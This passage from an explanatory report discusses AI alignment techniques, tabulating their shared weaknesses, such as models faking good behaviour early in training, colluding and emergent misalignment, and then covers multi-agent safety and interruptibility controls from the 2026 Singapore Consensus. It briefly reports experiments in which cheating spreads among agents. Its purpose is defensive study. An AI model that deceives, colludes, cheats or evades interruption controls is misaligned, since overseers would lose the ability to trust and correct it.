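- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will learn the aim without copying the supervisor's mistakes.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
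- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to an idea such as honesty, and change it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker models, trains a stronger model on the combined result, and repeats.

They asked whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions, and "yes" in the table means that it could. Two of the conditions are that safety costs more than companies will pay and that AI progress is extreme or sudden. Three more are that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, that they collude, and that narrow training on something like insecure code makes them misbehave much more widely (known as emergent misalignment). The last two are that judging work is no easier than doing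 it and that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | High cost | Sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
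| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are the cheapest, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that uses all three may therefore have much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only one weakness, the failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them and on this weakness, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

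The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not experimental results, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they warn in their discussion that it may be prone to both. A "yes" means only that failure is possible, so two techniques with identical rows could still fail at different times. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other controls that could catch a badly aligned model. It is more useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for than as an estimate of risk.

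### Containing failures among many agents

Aligning each agent would not prevent every accident, because agents that are safe on their own can still fail when they interact. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents. One of its ten principles is "multi-agent stability", meaning that a system of agents can withstand failures caused by their interactions.

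The contributors ask developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and to study how an error could spread or build up. Companies that use the agents should test them together, even if each agent has passed its own tests. Companies that share models or tools should also test across their systems, since a common weakness could affect them all.

Several of the measures they describe limit how far a failure can spread. A company can cap the number of agents working at once, restrict how many times one agent may pass a task to another, and run each agent in a separate compartment so that a crash in one doesn't affect the others. These limits loosen the coupling between agents, much as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft apart, but they also make the agents slower and less able to help one another.

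Vaid's experiments suggest that hiding agents' work from one another would slow the spread of cheating, but full separation would also block the warnings that helped to prevent it. A better design might let agents share warnings but not unchecked work. Researchers would have to test whether agents could abuse the warnings.

The contributors also want people to be able to interrupt agents through controls that the agents cannot alter. An operator could first slow an agent down, then pause it, isolate it and finally shut it off. Some companies are working on ways to undo several of an agent's actions at once. The contributors recommend requiring human approval only for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, because people who have to approve every action soon stop reading the requests.

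These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. The contributors describe multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles, and most of their examples show what companies have built or recommended, not how many failures these measures prevented. Designers also have to decide what state a stopped agent should leaves things in. A half-written report can safely wait, but an agent that has shut one valve and was about to open another may be more dangerous stopped than running, as Baidu's taxis were when they stopped on Wuhan's ring roads.
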